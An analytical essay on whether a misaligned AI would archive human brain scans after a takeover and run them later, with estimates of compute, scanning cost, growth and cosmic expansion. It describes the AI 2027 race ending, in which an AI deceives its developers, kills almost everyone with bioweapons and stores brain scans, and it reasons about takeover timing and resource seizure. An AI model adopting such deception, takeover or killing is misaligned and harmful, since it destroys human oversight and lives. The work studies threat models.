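# Whether a misaligned AI would store humanity first and run it later: the value of computing power just after a takeover

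## The scenario: taking control, storing people and running them later

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often ask what would happen to humanity if AI systems escaped human control. Most of the debate is about whether everyone would die or some people would survive. There is also a possible outcome in between, in which an AI in full control records the contents of human brains, stores the records, and runs them as thinking minds only later, if at all. One possible reason to wait is that computing power could be worth more to the AI in its first years than at any time afterwards. Running several billion people would take a lot of computing power, while storing their records would take very little.

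A misaligned AI is one whose goals go against what its developers intended. In a takeover, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the civilization that began on Earth. Both definitions follow *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The definition of takeover excludes cases in which humans sell their power in deals that the AIs largely honour, and cases in which emulated humans hold a real share of power.

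*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes two requirements for running a particular person on a computer, scanning and functionalization. Scanning reads out the state of that person's brain, meaning which neurons connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. Functionalization means knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change. An archive is stored information, or preserved brains, from which particular people could in principle be emulated, but nothing in it runs. An emulation is a running computer model of a person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Forum writers tend to say "upload" for both, so their "paused upload" is an item in an archive. Deferral is the policy of making the archive now and postponing emulation.

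Philosophers and forum writers disagree about whether an emulation would be the same person or only a copy with that person's memories. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person consented to it or would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, gives a detailed picture of such an archive. It describes how superhuman AI might arrive over a few years, with two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they offered the story as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note on the title, explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI at publication and that their median dates were somewhat later.

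In the "race" ending, a fictional American company keeps using a model called Agent-4 after its safety staff find signs that the model is working against them. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 then makes a deal with an equally misaligned Chinese system, and a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It has no rivals left, and by early 2030 its robot economy has filled large parts of the ocean and the special zones that governments granted it. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies in memory "for future study or revival". A footnote adds: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably."

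Five years later, the genomes and brain scans are still stored in a memory bank, the last remains of an earlier era. By 2035 the AI has turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the sun, and datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders cover Earth's surface. According to another footnote, the AI's motive is resources, which it could take from Mercury and the asteroids if it had some reason to preserve Earth.

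Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain the wait. Technical inability seems a poor explanation, because the scenario's own infographic makes mind uploading available by 2029, a year before the scans, as Vitalik Buterin (2025) pointed out in *My response to AI 2027*. (Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was instead arguing that the clean takeover is implausible, since people with technology of that order could also defend themselves.) A lack of resources is not a very good explanation either. In the same paragraph as the memory bank, the AI keeps bioengineered human-like creatures in office-like surroundings, where they look at readouts all day and approve of everything, because this satisfies some of its drives. An AI that has the resources for that in 2035 could presumably run a few of the dead. The story therefore illustrates the order of events, storage first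 and revival perhaps later, but gives little support to the idea that a shortage of computing power explains that order.

### Why the first years might matter most

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. For an AI that has just taken over, that alternative may well be growth, which means building more factories, chips and power stations that are then used to build still more. The doubling time is how long the AI's industry and computing power take to double.

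Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's computing power doubles every year and that running everyone would take a tenth of it on the first day. Ten years later the AI would have about a thousand times as much, and running everyone would take roughly one ten-thousandth of it. The scarcity period is the time before that, when running everyone would still take a noticeable share.

Now suppose the AI runs everyone from the first day anyway. Write $C$ for its computing power, $C_0$ for the amount on the first day, $c$ for the fixed amount that goes to people, and $r$ for the growth rate. If only the remainder contributes to growth, then

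$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,(C - c), \qquad C(t) = c + (C_0 - c)\,e^{rt}.$$

If $c$ is a tenth of $C_0$, the AI has about a tenth less computing power at every later date than it otherwise would. Since its computing power doubles every year, this puts it about eight weeks behind, and the delay stays the same as long as growth is exponential. In this simple model, the delay is the only downside for the AI of running people early, so the question is how much eight weeks matter to it.

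Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today will reach some distant galaxies but never others, because the gap to those grows faster than the light can close it. The boundary is now 16.5 billion light years away, measured by where galaxies are today. Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe lie inside it, and that share is shrinking. A probe travels more slowly than light, so it can reach somewhat fewer. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach despite cosmic expansion. The delay cost is the share of eventually reachable resources that the AI loses because its expansion starts later. These limits assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that they might not hold if the expansion did not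 keep accelerating.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that even an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for fuel, because extra energy early on would speed up its thinking, engineering or probes, and a faster start would let it reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. The same argument should apply to computing power.

### The argument for deferral

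Put together, the case for storing people first runs as follows.

1. Early computing power speeds growth, so whatever the AI spends on running people in its first years slows it down.
2. Early growth decides how much the AI finally reaches, because galaxies pass out of range and because rivals may take what it is slow to claim.
3. Storage is cheap and running is not.
4. The AI's reason for keeping people, whatever that is, does not depend on the date. Someone revived in a million years serves it as well as someone running today.

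Therefore the AI should store people now and run them later.

The next section uses engineering estimates to test premise 1 and the part of premise 3 about the resources needed to run people. Premise 2 depends on the cosmological calculations and the models of rivalry, which each have their own section. Thermodynamic theory also bears on premise 3, because running people may take fewer resources over very long times. The arguments about motive test premise 4. An AI could also accept every premise and still never run the people it stored. The section on experiments and records covers that possibility.

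No single source makes this whole argument. It is reconstructed here from separate literatures, most of which address other questions. The forum pieces are also speculative by their writers' own account. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as "very speculative", and Soares confirmed in the comments that he does not think about the question much. Buterin calls both *AI 2027* and his own reply "speculative".

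A reader's comment under Greenblatt's notes comes closest to describing deferral explicitly. The reader wrote that an AI that keeps uploads need not run them. It could leave them paused until it had a reason to start them, such as meeting another AI that values biological minds, and "Paused uploads are cheaper than running uploads." The reader thought such a meeting so unlikely that the pause amounts to death. Greenblatt agreed that an upload which never runs again counts as a death, but replied that running some uploads takes very few resources on a cosmic scale, so an AI with any motive at all to run them probably would. This is a good argument that some uploads would run, but an AI could run a thousand people during the scarcity period while leaving eight billion in storage.

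The sources for the other premises also contain arguments against premise 2. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Agent-5 is patient before the takeover because starting space colonization a few years later loses only "a tiny sliver of the lightcone", the region that Agent-5's actions could ever affect. In a comment under Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly argued that going a couple of days faster gains almost nothing for a society as a whole, though it can win one party to a conflict a much larger share of the total. If that is right, early computing power is valuable mainly because of rivals, and Consensus-1, which has none on Earth, would have little need to hurry.

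Premise 3 leaves out the work of making the archive. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning even one human brain will always be a large physical undertaking. An AI that wanted to store everyone would have to do it billions of times, in the period when its machines are scarcest. Greenblatt thinks the main burden of keeping people as uploads is the delay while the AI rounds them up and scans them before they die. On that view, storing people is the demanding step, and running them a few decades later would take almost none of the AI's resources. The AI could put off part of the work by preserving the brains and scanning them later, but it would still have to collect and treat them in time.

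The argument assumes a patient AI, meaning one with a low discount rate. A discount rate is the rate at which an agent values a result less because it comes later. An AI with a high discount rate would see little point in a revival millions of years away, so it would have little reason to keep an archive. It would also care less about distant galaxies, which take millions or billions of years to reach, and this would make premise 2 much weaker.

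### Three dates that "later" can mean

The earliest date for running the stored people comes after the first industrial growth, years to decades after takeover, when the scarcity period ends. Premises 1 to 3 support waiting only until then. Once running everyone takes a negligible share of the AI's computing power, the AI gives up almost nothing by doing it. If it still leaves the archive untouched, it must have some other reason, or no motive to run anyone.

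A much later possible date is when the AI meets another civilization that might buy the stored people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save human brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, there are theoretical reasons to expect no aliens until fifty million light years beyond the edge of the galaxy. No probe could cross that distance in under fifty million years, and a meeting may well be hundreds of millions of years off or more. The sale would not necessarily involve waking anyone. Another commenter under Greenblatt's notes observed that some buyers might prefer a pristine copy in stasis to people who had lived for millions of years in poor conditions.

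The most distant date lies in a much colder universe, hundreds of billions of years away. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, which is proportional to the temperature at which the computer releases its waste heat:

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. The universe cools as it expands, so a given store of energy pays for more computing the longer its owner waits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the possible gain at a factor of $10^{30}$ and suggested that advanced civilizations expand early, secure their raw materials and then sleep. They give two dates at which waking up might make sense. In about 270 billion years, further cooling stops helping with the correction of errors. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background radiation falls to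 a floor temperature set by the expansion itself, and waiting brings no further gain.

Sandberg and colleagues were trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens and were not writing about stored humans. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes that a civilization gains anything by waiting before it has taken and fully used all the matter within its reach. The cold-universe date also has little to do with the value of early computing power. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have cut our small group of galaxies off from all the others. Competition for galaxies would therefore end more than 100 billion years before the earlier of the two waking dates, so an AI that left its archive untouched until then would be waiting because computing takes less energy in the cold.

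## Engineering estimates: how long computing power would be scarce

The scarcity period ends when running everyone would take a negligible share of the AI's computing power. How long that takes depends on how much computing power the AI starts with, how fast it can build more, and how much eight billion people would need. The amount needed per person is by far the least certain of these numbers. But because the AI's computing power grows exponentially, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the length of the scarcity period by only about ten doubling times.

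### Computing power at the start

Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines the unit by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs up to about $2 \times 10^{15}$ of these operations a second.

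Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of them were running, because data centres take months to install new chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. At that rate the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, or $10^{23}$ operations a second.

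An AI that took over at that point and captured every chip would start with 50 million H100-equivalents. An AI that took over later would start with more and have fewer doublings to wait for. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, projects 100 million by the end of 2027.

### What running one person takes

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements of brain emulation "radically uncertain". A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second for one human brain. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. A model that tracks only the signals between neurons would be near the bottom, and one that tracks the chemistry inside every cell would be near the top.

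*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* works through a case in between, in which each neuron consists of five connected segments with their own voltages, and synapses grow stronger or weaker with recent use. Running this brain at human speed takes $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 chip can do only $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ of these a second, because its fastest circuits only multiply matrices, which does not help here. One person would therefore need about 200,000 chips. But most synapses are idle at any given moment, and a program that skips the idle ones and uses less precise numbers needs only $3 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, even with the extra work of modelling how synapses learn.

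Memory then becomes the limit. The state of all the synapses takes up three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). All of it has to be in fast memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. The resulting estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per person, with 20,000 as the central figure. That figure looks somewhat optimistic, since three petabytes would fill 37,500 chips and five would fill 62,500. The AI could fit a person on 20,000 chips only if it could compress the data, for example by leaving out synapses that hardly matter.

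People often cite a much lower estimate from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote in 2020 that $10^{15}$ operations a second, about half of one H100, would probably be enough to match the tasks that a human brain performs. His estimate is for doing those tasks by any method, not for emulating a particular brain. An AI might bring the computing power needed for an emulation closer to that figure by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers this plausible for a person's next few seconds of behaviour and much less certain for how someone's memories and beliefs develop over years. The smaller network might also fail to count as the person.

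The table below shows the results of multiplying by eight billion. Its last three columns show how many times the AI's computing power would have to double, starting from 50 million H100-equivalents.

| Need per person | H100-equivalents for everyone | Multiple of the starting stock | Doublings until everyone fits | Doublings until everyone takes a thousandth | Doublings until everyone takes a millionth |
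|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ operations a second (Carlsmith) | 4 billion | 80 | 7 | 17 | 27 |
| 10,000 H100s | 80 trillion | 1.6 million | 21 | 31 | 41 |
| 20,000 H100s | 160 trillion | 3.2 million | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| 40,000 H100s | 320 trillion | 6.4 million | 23 | 33 | 43 |
| $10^{30}$ operations a second | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | $8 \times 10^{16}$ | 57 | 67 | 77 |

In the central case, the AI would have about one three-millionth of the chips needed to run everyone at takeover. Most people would have to wait for many doublings in the number of chips, even if the AI had no better use for its computing power.

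An AI could spare the computing power for a small group much sooner. Running one person would take 0.04% of the starting stock, and running a thousand would take 40%. After ten doublings, running a thousand would take 0.04%. The share needed to run a thousand people would fall to any given level about 23 doublings before the share needed to run everyone did. If an AI wanted to run people at all, we should therefore expect it to start with a few.

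The AI could also run people slowly, in turns, because one emulation's state can sit in ordinary storage while another uses the fast memory. With a thousandth of the chips needed to run everyone at normal speed, everyone would live at about a thousandth of that speed, ignoring the work of moving the data. They would presumably notice only through what they learned of the outside world. In the central case, though, the starting stock would give each person about ten seconds of experience a year.

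### What storing one person takes

Storing people takes far fewer resources than running them, although eight billion archives would not be trivial to store at first. At three to five petabytes each, they would total $2.4$ to $4 \times 10^{25}$ bytes. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) gives a lower figure of 10 to 100 terabytes per brain, which would make the total 30 to 500 times smaller. But that figure estimates the information a brain stores, and a working emulation may need much more.

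At $30 a terabyte, the price AI Impacts used, storing one person's three to five petabytes would cost $90,000 to $150,000. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one person would cost about $40,000 an hour, at $2 per H100-hour. Storing a person's data therefore costs about as much as running that person for three hours. Storing everyone's data would cost roughly $1 quadrillion, or about nine years of world economic output. Running everyone for one year would cost about 25,000 years of world economic output.

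These prices come from a human economy and would not apply after a takeover, but the ratio between them is a rough guide to the hardware involved. The claim that storing people takes much less hardware than running them therefore holds up well for data the AI already has, though getting that data is the difficult part.

### Scanning as the expensive step

Connectomics is the mapping of the wiring between neurons. Researchers slice brain tissue into very thin sections, image them under an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron through the images. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that this would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a figure of four years, for a brain of 500 cubic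 millimetres. These figures imply that one microscope needs about eight to ten weeks per cubic millimetre.

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Imaging it at the same speed would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the same budget for a human connectome.

Expansion microscopy may be a cheaper route. Technicians swell the tissue in a gel to 16 to 24 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses. Antibody stains can also identify the receptor molecules in a synapse, which electron microscopy alone cannot do. The best current method images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or one cubic millimetre in about nine months. Faster microscopes exist but lack the resolution. If someone combined them with the best tissue preparation,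 imaging a cubic millimetre would take about five days, and imaging a whole human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

Better AI would remove some of the work. The Wellcome Trust expected imaging a mouse brain to cost $200–300 million, and correcting the software's tracing errors by hand to cost another $7–21 billion. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take them about 300 billion hours. An AI capable of taking over could presumably do this correction itself. It would still have to embed, swell, stain and image 1.2 million blocks of tissue per brain, which takes 1,000 to 2,000 worker-years of laboratory labour.

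For eight billion people, that adds up to about $10^{14}$ microscope-years and 8 to 16 trillion worker-years. A hundred million robots, each as productive as a human laboratory worker, would need 80,000 to 160,000 years. To finish in one year, the AI would need about 200 cubic kilometres of gel in process at any time.

Scanning one brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres produces about $10^{21}$ bytes of images, some 250,000 times as much as the wiring data the AI would keep. It would have to extract the wiring during the scan and discard the images as it went.

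The cost of scanning is a serious objection to the plan of scanning everyone at once. At today's prices, scanning one person costs as much as running that person for about eleven years, and the AI would face this expense at the start, when it has the fewest machines. The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which robots scan the dead in 2030, does not address this problem. It would need either an enormous scanning industry by that year or a much better method. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* doubts that even a superintelligence would find such a method, since any method has to get petabytes of information out of 1.2 litres of tissue at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. This is more of a hunch than a proof, because the paper's search for alternatives was, by its own account, not thorough.

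### Preserving brains first and scanning them later

The AI would not have to scan anyone in the first years. Chemical fixation, which locks the tissue's molecules in place, is the first step of scanning, and the AI could stop there. It could also freeze the brains. All eight billion would fit into a cube a little over 200 metres a side. The AI could then delay the resource-intensive work of scanning until its industry had grown a millionfold.

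If, for illustration, a robot needs one day to collect and treat one person, 100 million robots would finish in 80 days. That is a noticeable use of robots during the early period, but hundreds of thousands of times less work than scanning. An archive of preserved brains therefore fits the argument for deferral much better than an archive of data.

The AI would also have a technical reason to wait, because a scan is useless without functionalization, and even advanced AI would need time to learn how to do that. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature before experiments on them can begin, and the AI would want to test the method on mice before relying on it for humans. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the first human emulation would come at least six months after AI that can do all human work, and more likely over a year after. An AI that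 took over before the first human emulation could not run anybody at first.

Preserving brains before scanning them gives the AI time to work out which molecules it needs to record. Scanning destroys the tissue, so if the AI scans a brain and later discovers that it missed an important molecule, that person is lost. But the fixative might wash out or alter a molecule that turns out to matter, and if the AI had preserved everyone in the same way, the error would affect all eight billion people.

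The other way to put off scanning is to leave people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 20,000 H100s needed to emulate one person on today's chips would draw 22 megawatts, about 200,000 times as much power as that person's body. As long as this holds, an AI that wanted people to go on thinking during the scarcity period would do best not to emulate them. But living people also need land, air and a tolerable climate, and an AI might want to use those for something else or might see people as a threat.

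### How fast the AI's computing power could double

AI computing power already doubles in less than a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, after even faster growth in 2023. *Compute Forecast* expected the total stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, doubling every ten months. It split this into a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from making more of them.

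This pace is weak evidence of what would happen over forty doublings. Companies have achieved it mostly by spending a rising share of the world's money on chips. Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and argues that this growth cannot go on for long unless AI begins to speed up the whole economy. An AI that controlled everything could raise the share from 1% to at most 100%, which is fewer than seven doublings. In the table's central case, it takes 32 doublings before running everyone would use only a thousandth of the AI's computing power. The remaining doublings would have to come from better chips and from an industry that builds more of itself.

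Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an industry could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry uses. In a simplified form, the calculation looks for the highest growth rate $g$ that satisfies

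$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here $x$ is the output of every industry. $Ax$ is what the industries use up in production, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $Bx$ is all the equipment the industries need to produce $x$. The remaining output goes into expansion. Human workers do not appear in the equation because robots and chips, which the economy makes like any other goods, take their place.

Binder finds that output would double roughly every year. Today's economy grows more slowly mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. A new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so there is little point in investing more. Robots could staff the factories, and they cost little compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks.

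Including construction time, the doubling time is longer than a year but well under two, and without fossil fuels it is closer to two years. The yearly doubling also applies only to an economy that has already automated itself. Binder expects the first doubling of total production from today's economy to take several years, because there are few robots and machine tools to build more with. Human workers would do much of the building during those years, and an AI that had just killed them would have to manage without their labor. This gives an AI a reason to delay the takeover until its robots can maintain and expand its industry, as Agent-5 and Consensus-1 do in *AI 2027*. The worst of the scarcity might then have passed before the takeover.

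Growth could also be faster than Binder estimates, because the estimate assumes that technology stands still, and Binder thinks this assumption would fail within a few doublings. It is hard to say how much faster a superintelligent AI could go. A doubling time of one month is a guess, but it does not seem physically impossible. Duckweed, a small water plant, can double its mass in a few days using sunlight and dissolved nutrients, although factories that make advanced chips are far more complicated.

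In the central case, running everyone would take a thousandth of the AI's computing power after about 63 years if that power doubled every two years, after 32 years if it doubled every year, and after less than three years if it doubled every month.

### How much running people early would slow the AI down

The growth equation from the first section, $dC/dt = r\,(C - c)$, also gives the delay for an AI that starts running people later. Suppose the AI keeps everyone in storage until its computing power reaches $C_s$, and from that moment spends the fixed amount $c$ on running them all. After a further time $t$ it has

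$$C(t) = c + (C_s - c)\,e^{rt},$$

while an AI that went on storing them would have $C_s e^{rt}$. Once both have grown a great deal, the single $c$ at the front no longer matters, and the AI that runs people has a fraction $1 - c/C_s$ of what the other has. To make up for this it has to grow for an extra time $\Delta$ such that $e^{r\Delta}(1 - c/C_s) = 1$. Therefore

$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{C_s}\right) = -T \log_2\left(1 - \frac{c}{C_s}\right),$$

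where $T = (\ln 2)/r$ is the doubling time. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because real growth would be much less regular.

If running everyone takes half of the AI's computing power and the doubling time is one year, the delay is exactly one year. If the AI waits for ten more doublings, running everyone takes about one two-thousandth of its computing power, and the delay is about six hours. Waiting ten years therefore shortens the delay by almost a year, while waiting another ten would shorten it by only about six more hours.

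If running everyone would take 100 times the computing power the AI has at takeover, which is close to the Carlsmith case in the table, the share falls to a millionth after about 27 doublings. That takes 27 years if computing power doubles every year and a little over two years if it doubles every month. In the central case, it takes 42 years and three and a half years, respectively. By then, the delay from running everyone is less than a minute at either doubling rate.

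The formula has no solution when $c$ is larger than $C_s$, because the AI does not have enough computing power to run everyone. In the central case, this is true for the first 22 doublings. Over roughly the next ten, the delay from running everyone falls from something like a year to about half a day, assuming one-year doublings. Only in this window does the AI gain significant growth by leaving everyone in storage when it could run them. Whether a year's delay matters to the AI depends on how many galaxies it would lose as a result and on whether it has rivals.

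The AI could choose to run a small group of people from the first day. If it started with 50 million H100-equivalents, running one person from then on would delay it by about five hours, and running 250 people would delay it by about eight weeks. These are fairly long delays for so few people, which gives some support to the claim that early computing power is precious. But the delay halves each time the AI's computing power doubles before it starts running them. If it waited for ten doublings, running 250 people would delay it by little more than an hour.

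All of this assumes that people take a fixed amount of computing power. If they took a fixed share, the AI would fall further behind where it would otherwise have been every year. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests only half of its output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. After ten years it has doubled six times instead of ten and is a sixteenth of the size. This might happen to an AI that let emulated people copy themselves freely, or speed themselves up as hardware improved. It would not happen if the AI ran eight billion people at a constant speed.

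### Whether computing power is what limits growth

In the growth equation, new computing power depends only on existing computing power. The AI would also need electricity, materials, factories and robots, and a shortage of any of these could limit how fast it adds more.

In Binder's automated economy, robots and chips make up only a small part of output, and making them ten times as expensive would hardly affect growth. This suggests that the equation overstates how much running people would delay the AI. Suppose that computing makes up a twentieth of the AI's industry and that running everyone would take half of the computing. If the AI could replace the lost chips by building a few more of them and slightly less of everything else, it would give up only one fortieth of its industry. If that industry doubled every year, the delay would be about two weeks instead of a year.

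However, an AI cannot quickly turn excavators into chips, so in the short run a shortage of chips could matter more than this suggests. Binder also deliberately leaves out the use of computing power for research. If an AI in its first year could use its chips to design better chips, robots or factories, its growth rate would depend on how much thinking it does early on. This is probably the best reason to believe that computing power would be especially valuable in the first years. The faster growth would also shorten the period of scarcity.

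Robots may well be scarcer than chips at first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production has been doubling about every three years, far more slowly than the production of computing power. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, but far fewer than the hundred million robots in the examples above. Output also cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open.

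An AI that took over in these conditions would have plenty of computing power for planning but too few robots to carry out the plans. Extra thinking would then be worth less to it, apart from research that helps it build robots, and running a few hundred people might barely slow its growth. Making the archive, however, takes robots. If robots are the bottleneck, the argument for deferral has the tradeoff partly backwards, because preserving everyone would use more of the scarcest resource than running a few people would.

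Energy becomes the limit later. At 22 megawatts each, eight billion emulations would draw about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ watts, roughly the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power draw of 15 million H100-equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, which would lower the total by at most about 40%. With today's chips, then, the scarcity period could not end on Earth, because the AI's industry would be using all the available sunlight at about the point where it could first run everyone, leaving none for anything else.

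Far more power is available in space. The sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, two billion times what running everyone would take. If a swarm of solar collectors caught one two-thousandth of this light, running everyone would take a millionth of the swarm's power. Fifty million H100-equivalents draw about 55 gigawatts. Starting from there, the AI could double its power supply about 52 times before it used the sun's whole output, and the central case needs only 42 doublings. In *AI 2027*, the AI has rings of satellites around the sun five years after it kills almost everyone. This would require doublings much faster than one a year, or a very large industry at the start.

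At the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, $10^{30}$ operations a second per person, running everyone on today's chips would still take more than ten times the power of the sun. If emulation needs that much detail, running everyone would have to wait for far better computers or for energy from other stars.

Improving computers could matter as much as building more of them. The equation keeps $c$ fixed, but the AI would presumably find more efficient ways to run an emulation. If $c$ halved every time the AI's industry doubled, scarcity would end after half as many doublings. There seems to be a lot of room for improvement, because a living brain uses only about 20 watts, roughly a millionth of what the 20,000 H100s would draw. With hardware that efficient, eight billion people would need about 160 gigawatts, or three times what 50 million H100-equivalents draw now. An AI that achieved this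 on Earth could run everyone without building anything in space, and after ten or so further doublings, doing so would take a very small share of its resources.

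## Cosmological calculations: what a year's delay costs

Running people early would delay the AI by between a few seconds and about a year, depending on when it started running them. Every later step would be delayed by the same amount, including the launch of its first probes to other galaxies. The AI's loss depends mainly on how fast galaxies are going out of reach.

### Why galaxies go out of reach

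Cosmologists describe the expansion of space with a scale factor, $a(t)$. It is the distance between two far-apart galaxies at time $t$, divided by the distance between them today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when those distances have doubled.

Imagine a map that shows every distant galaxy where it is today, and a beam of light that leaves Earth now. The beam crosses one light year of space every year. But once distances have doubled, a light year of space is only half a light year on the map, so the beam makes half as much progress towards the galaxies ahead of it. The farthest point on the map that it can ever reach is at a distance of

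$$R = c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{a(t)}.$$

If the expansion were steady or slowing down, this integral would grow without limit, and the light would eventually reach every galaxy. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the integral has a limit because the model includes dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and speeds up the expansion, and whose density never falls. Ord calculates that in this model distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, the beam would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the previous 12 billion, so the total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. The actual limit is 16.5 billion light years because space is currently expanding a little faster than this.

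Light sent now can still reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, even though those more than 14.4 billion light years away are already receding faster than light. The expansion of the space behind the light helps carry it forward.

A probe that maintains a constant fraction of the speed of light can travel that fraction of the distance light could. The number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so a probe at half the speed of light can reach an eighth of the galaxies light could, and a probe at a tenth of the speed of light can reach a thousandth. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so to maintain its speed it has to fire its engines again or stop on the way and relaunch.

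### Launching a probe to every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could send a probe to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show how puzzling the absence of aliens is, but their scheme would work equally well for an AI after a takeover.

The AI would begin with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. It would use their power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and build more solar collectors, which would power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch of material takes five years to process. At that rate, the AI would use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four, and surround the sun with a swarm of collectors.

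The swarm then powers giant electromagnetic guns that fire the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and everything else it needs from the material it finds. The rest of the probe is mostly fuel for slowing down at its destination. Faster probes need better rockets, as the table shows. The last column shows how long the launches would use all the swarm's power, assuming the swarm turned a third of the sun's light into usable energy.

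| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Farthest distance (billion light years) | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

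These probes coast, so the slowest gets only 4 billion light years, not the 8 billion it would cover at a constant speed. The energy figures include spare probes, with two sent to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. At the highest speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. Dust is one of the weakest points of the scheme. By the paper's estimate, ten times as many large grains in intergalactic space would make it hard to get beyond our group of galaxies. The 30-gram replicator is also a bold assumption. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, powering the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years.

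By the time of the launches, running people would no longer take meaningful resources from the probes. Running all eight billion people on today's chips would use a little over a billionth of the swarm's power. Diverting that much during the six hours of fusion launches would delay the last probe by about 30 microseconds. If the AI loses any galaxies by running people, it would be because doing so slowed the growth of its industry before the launches.

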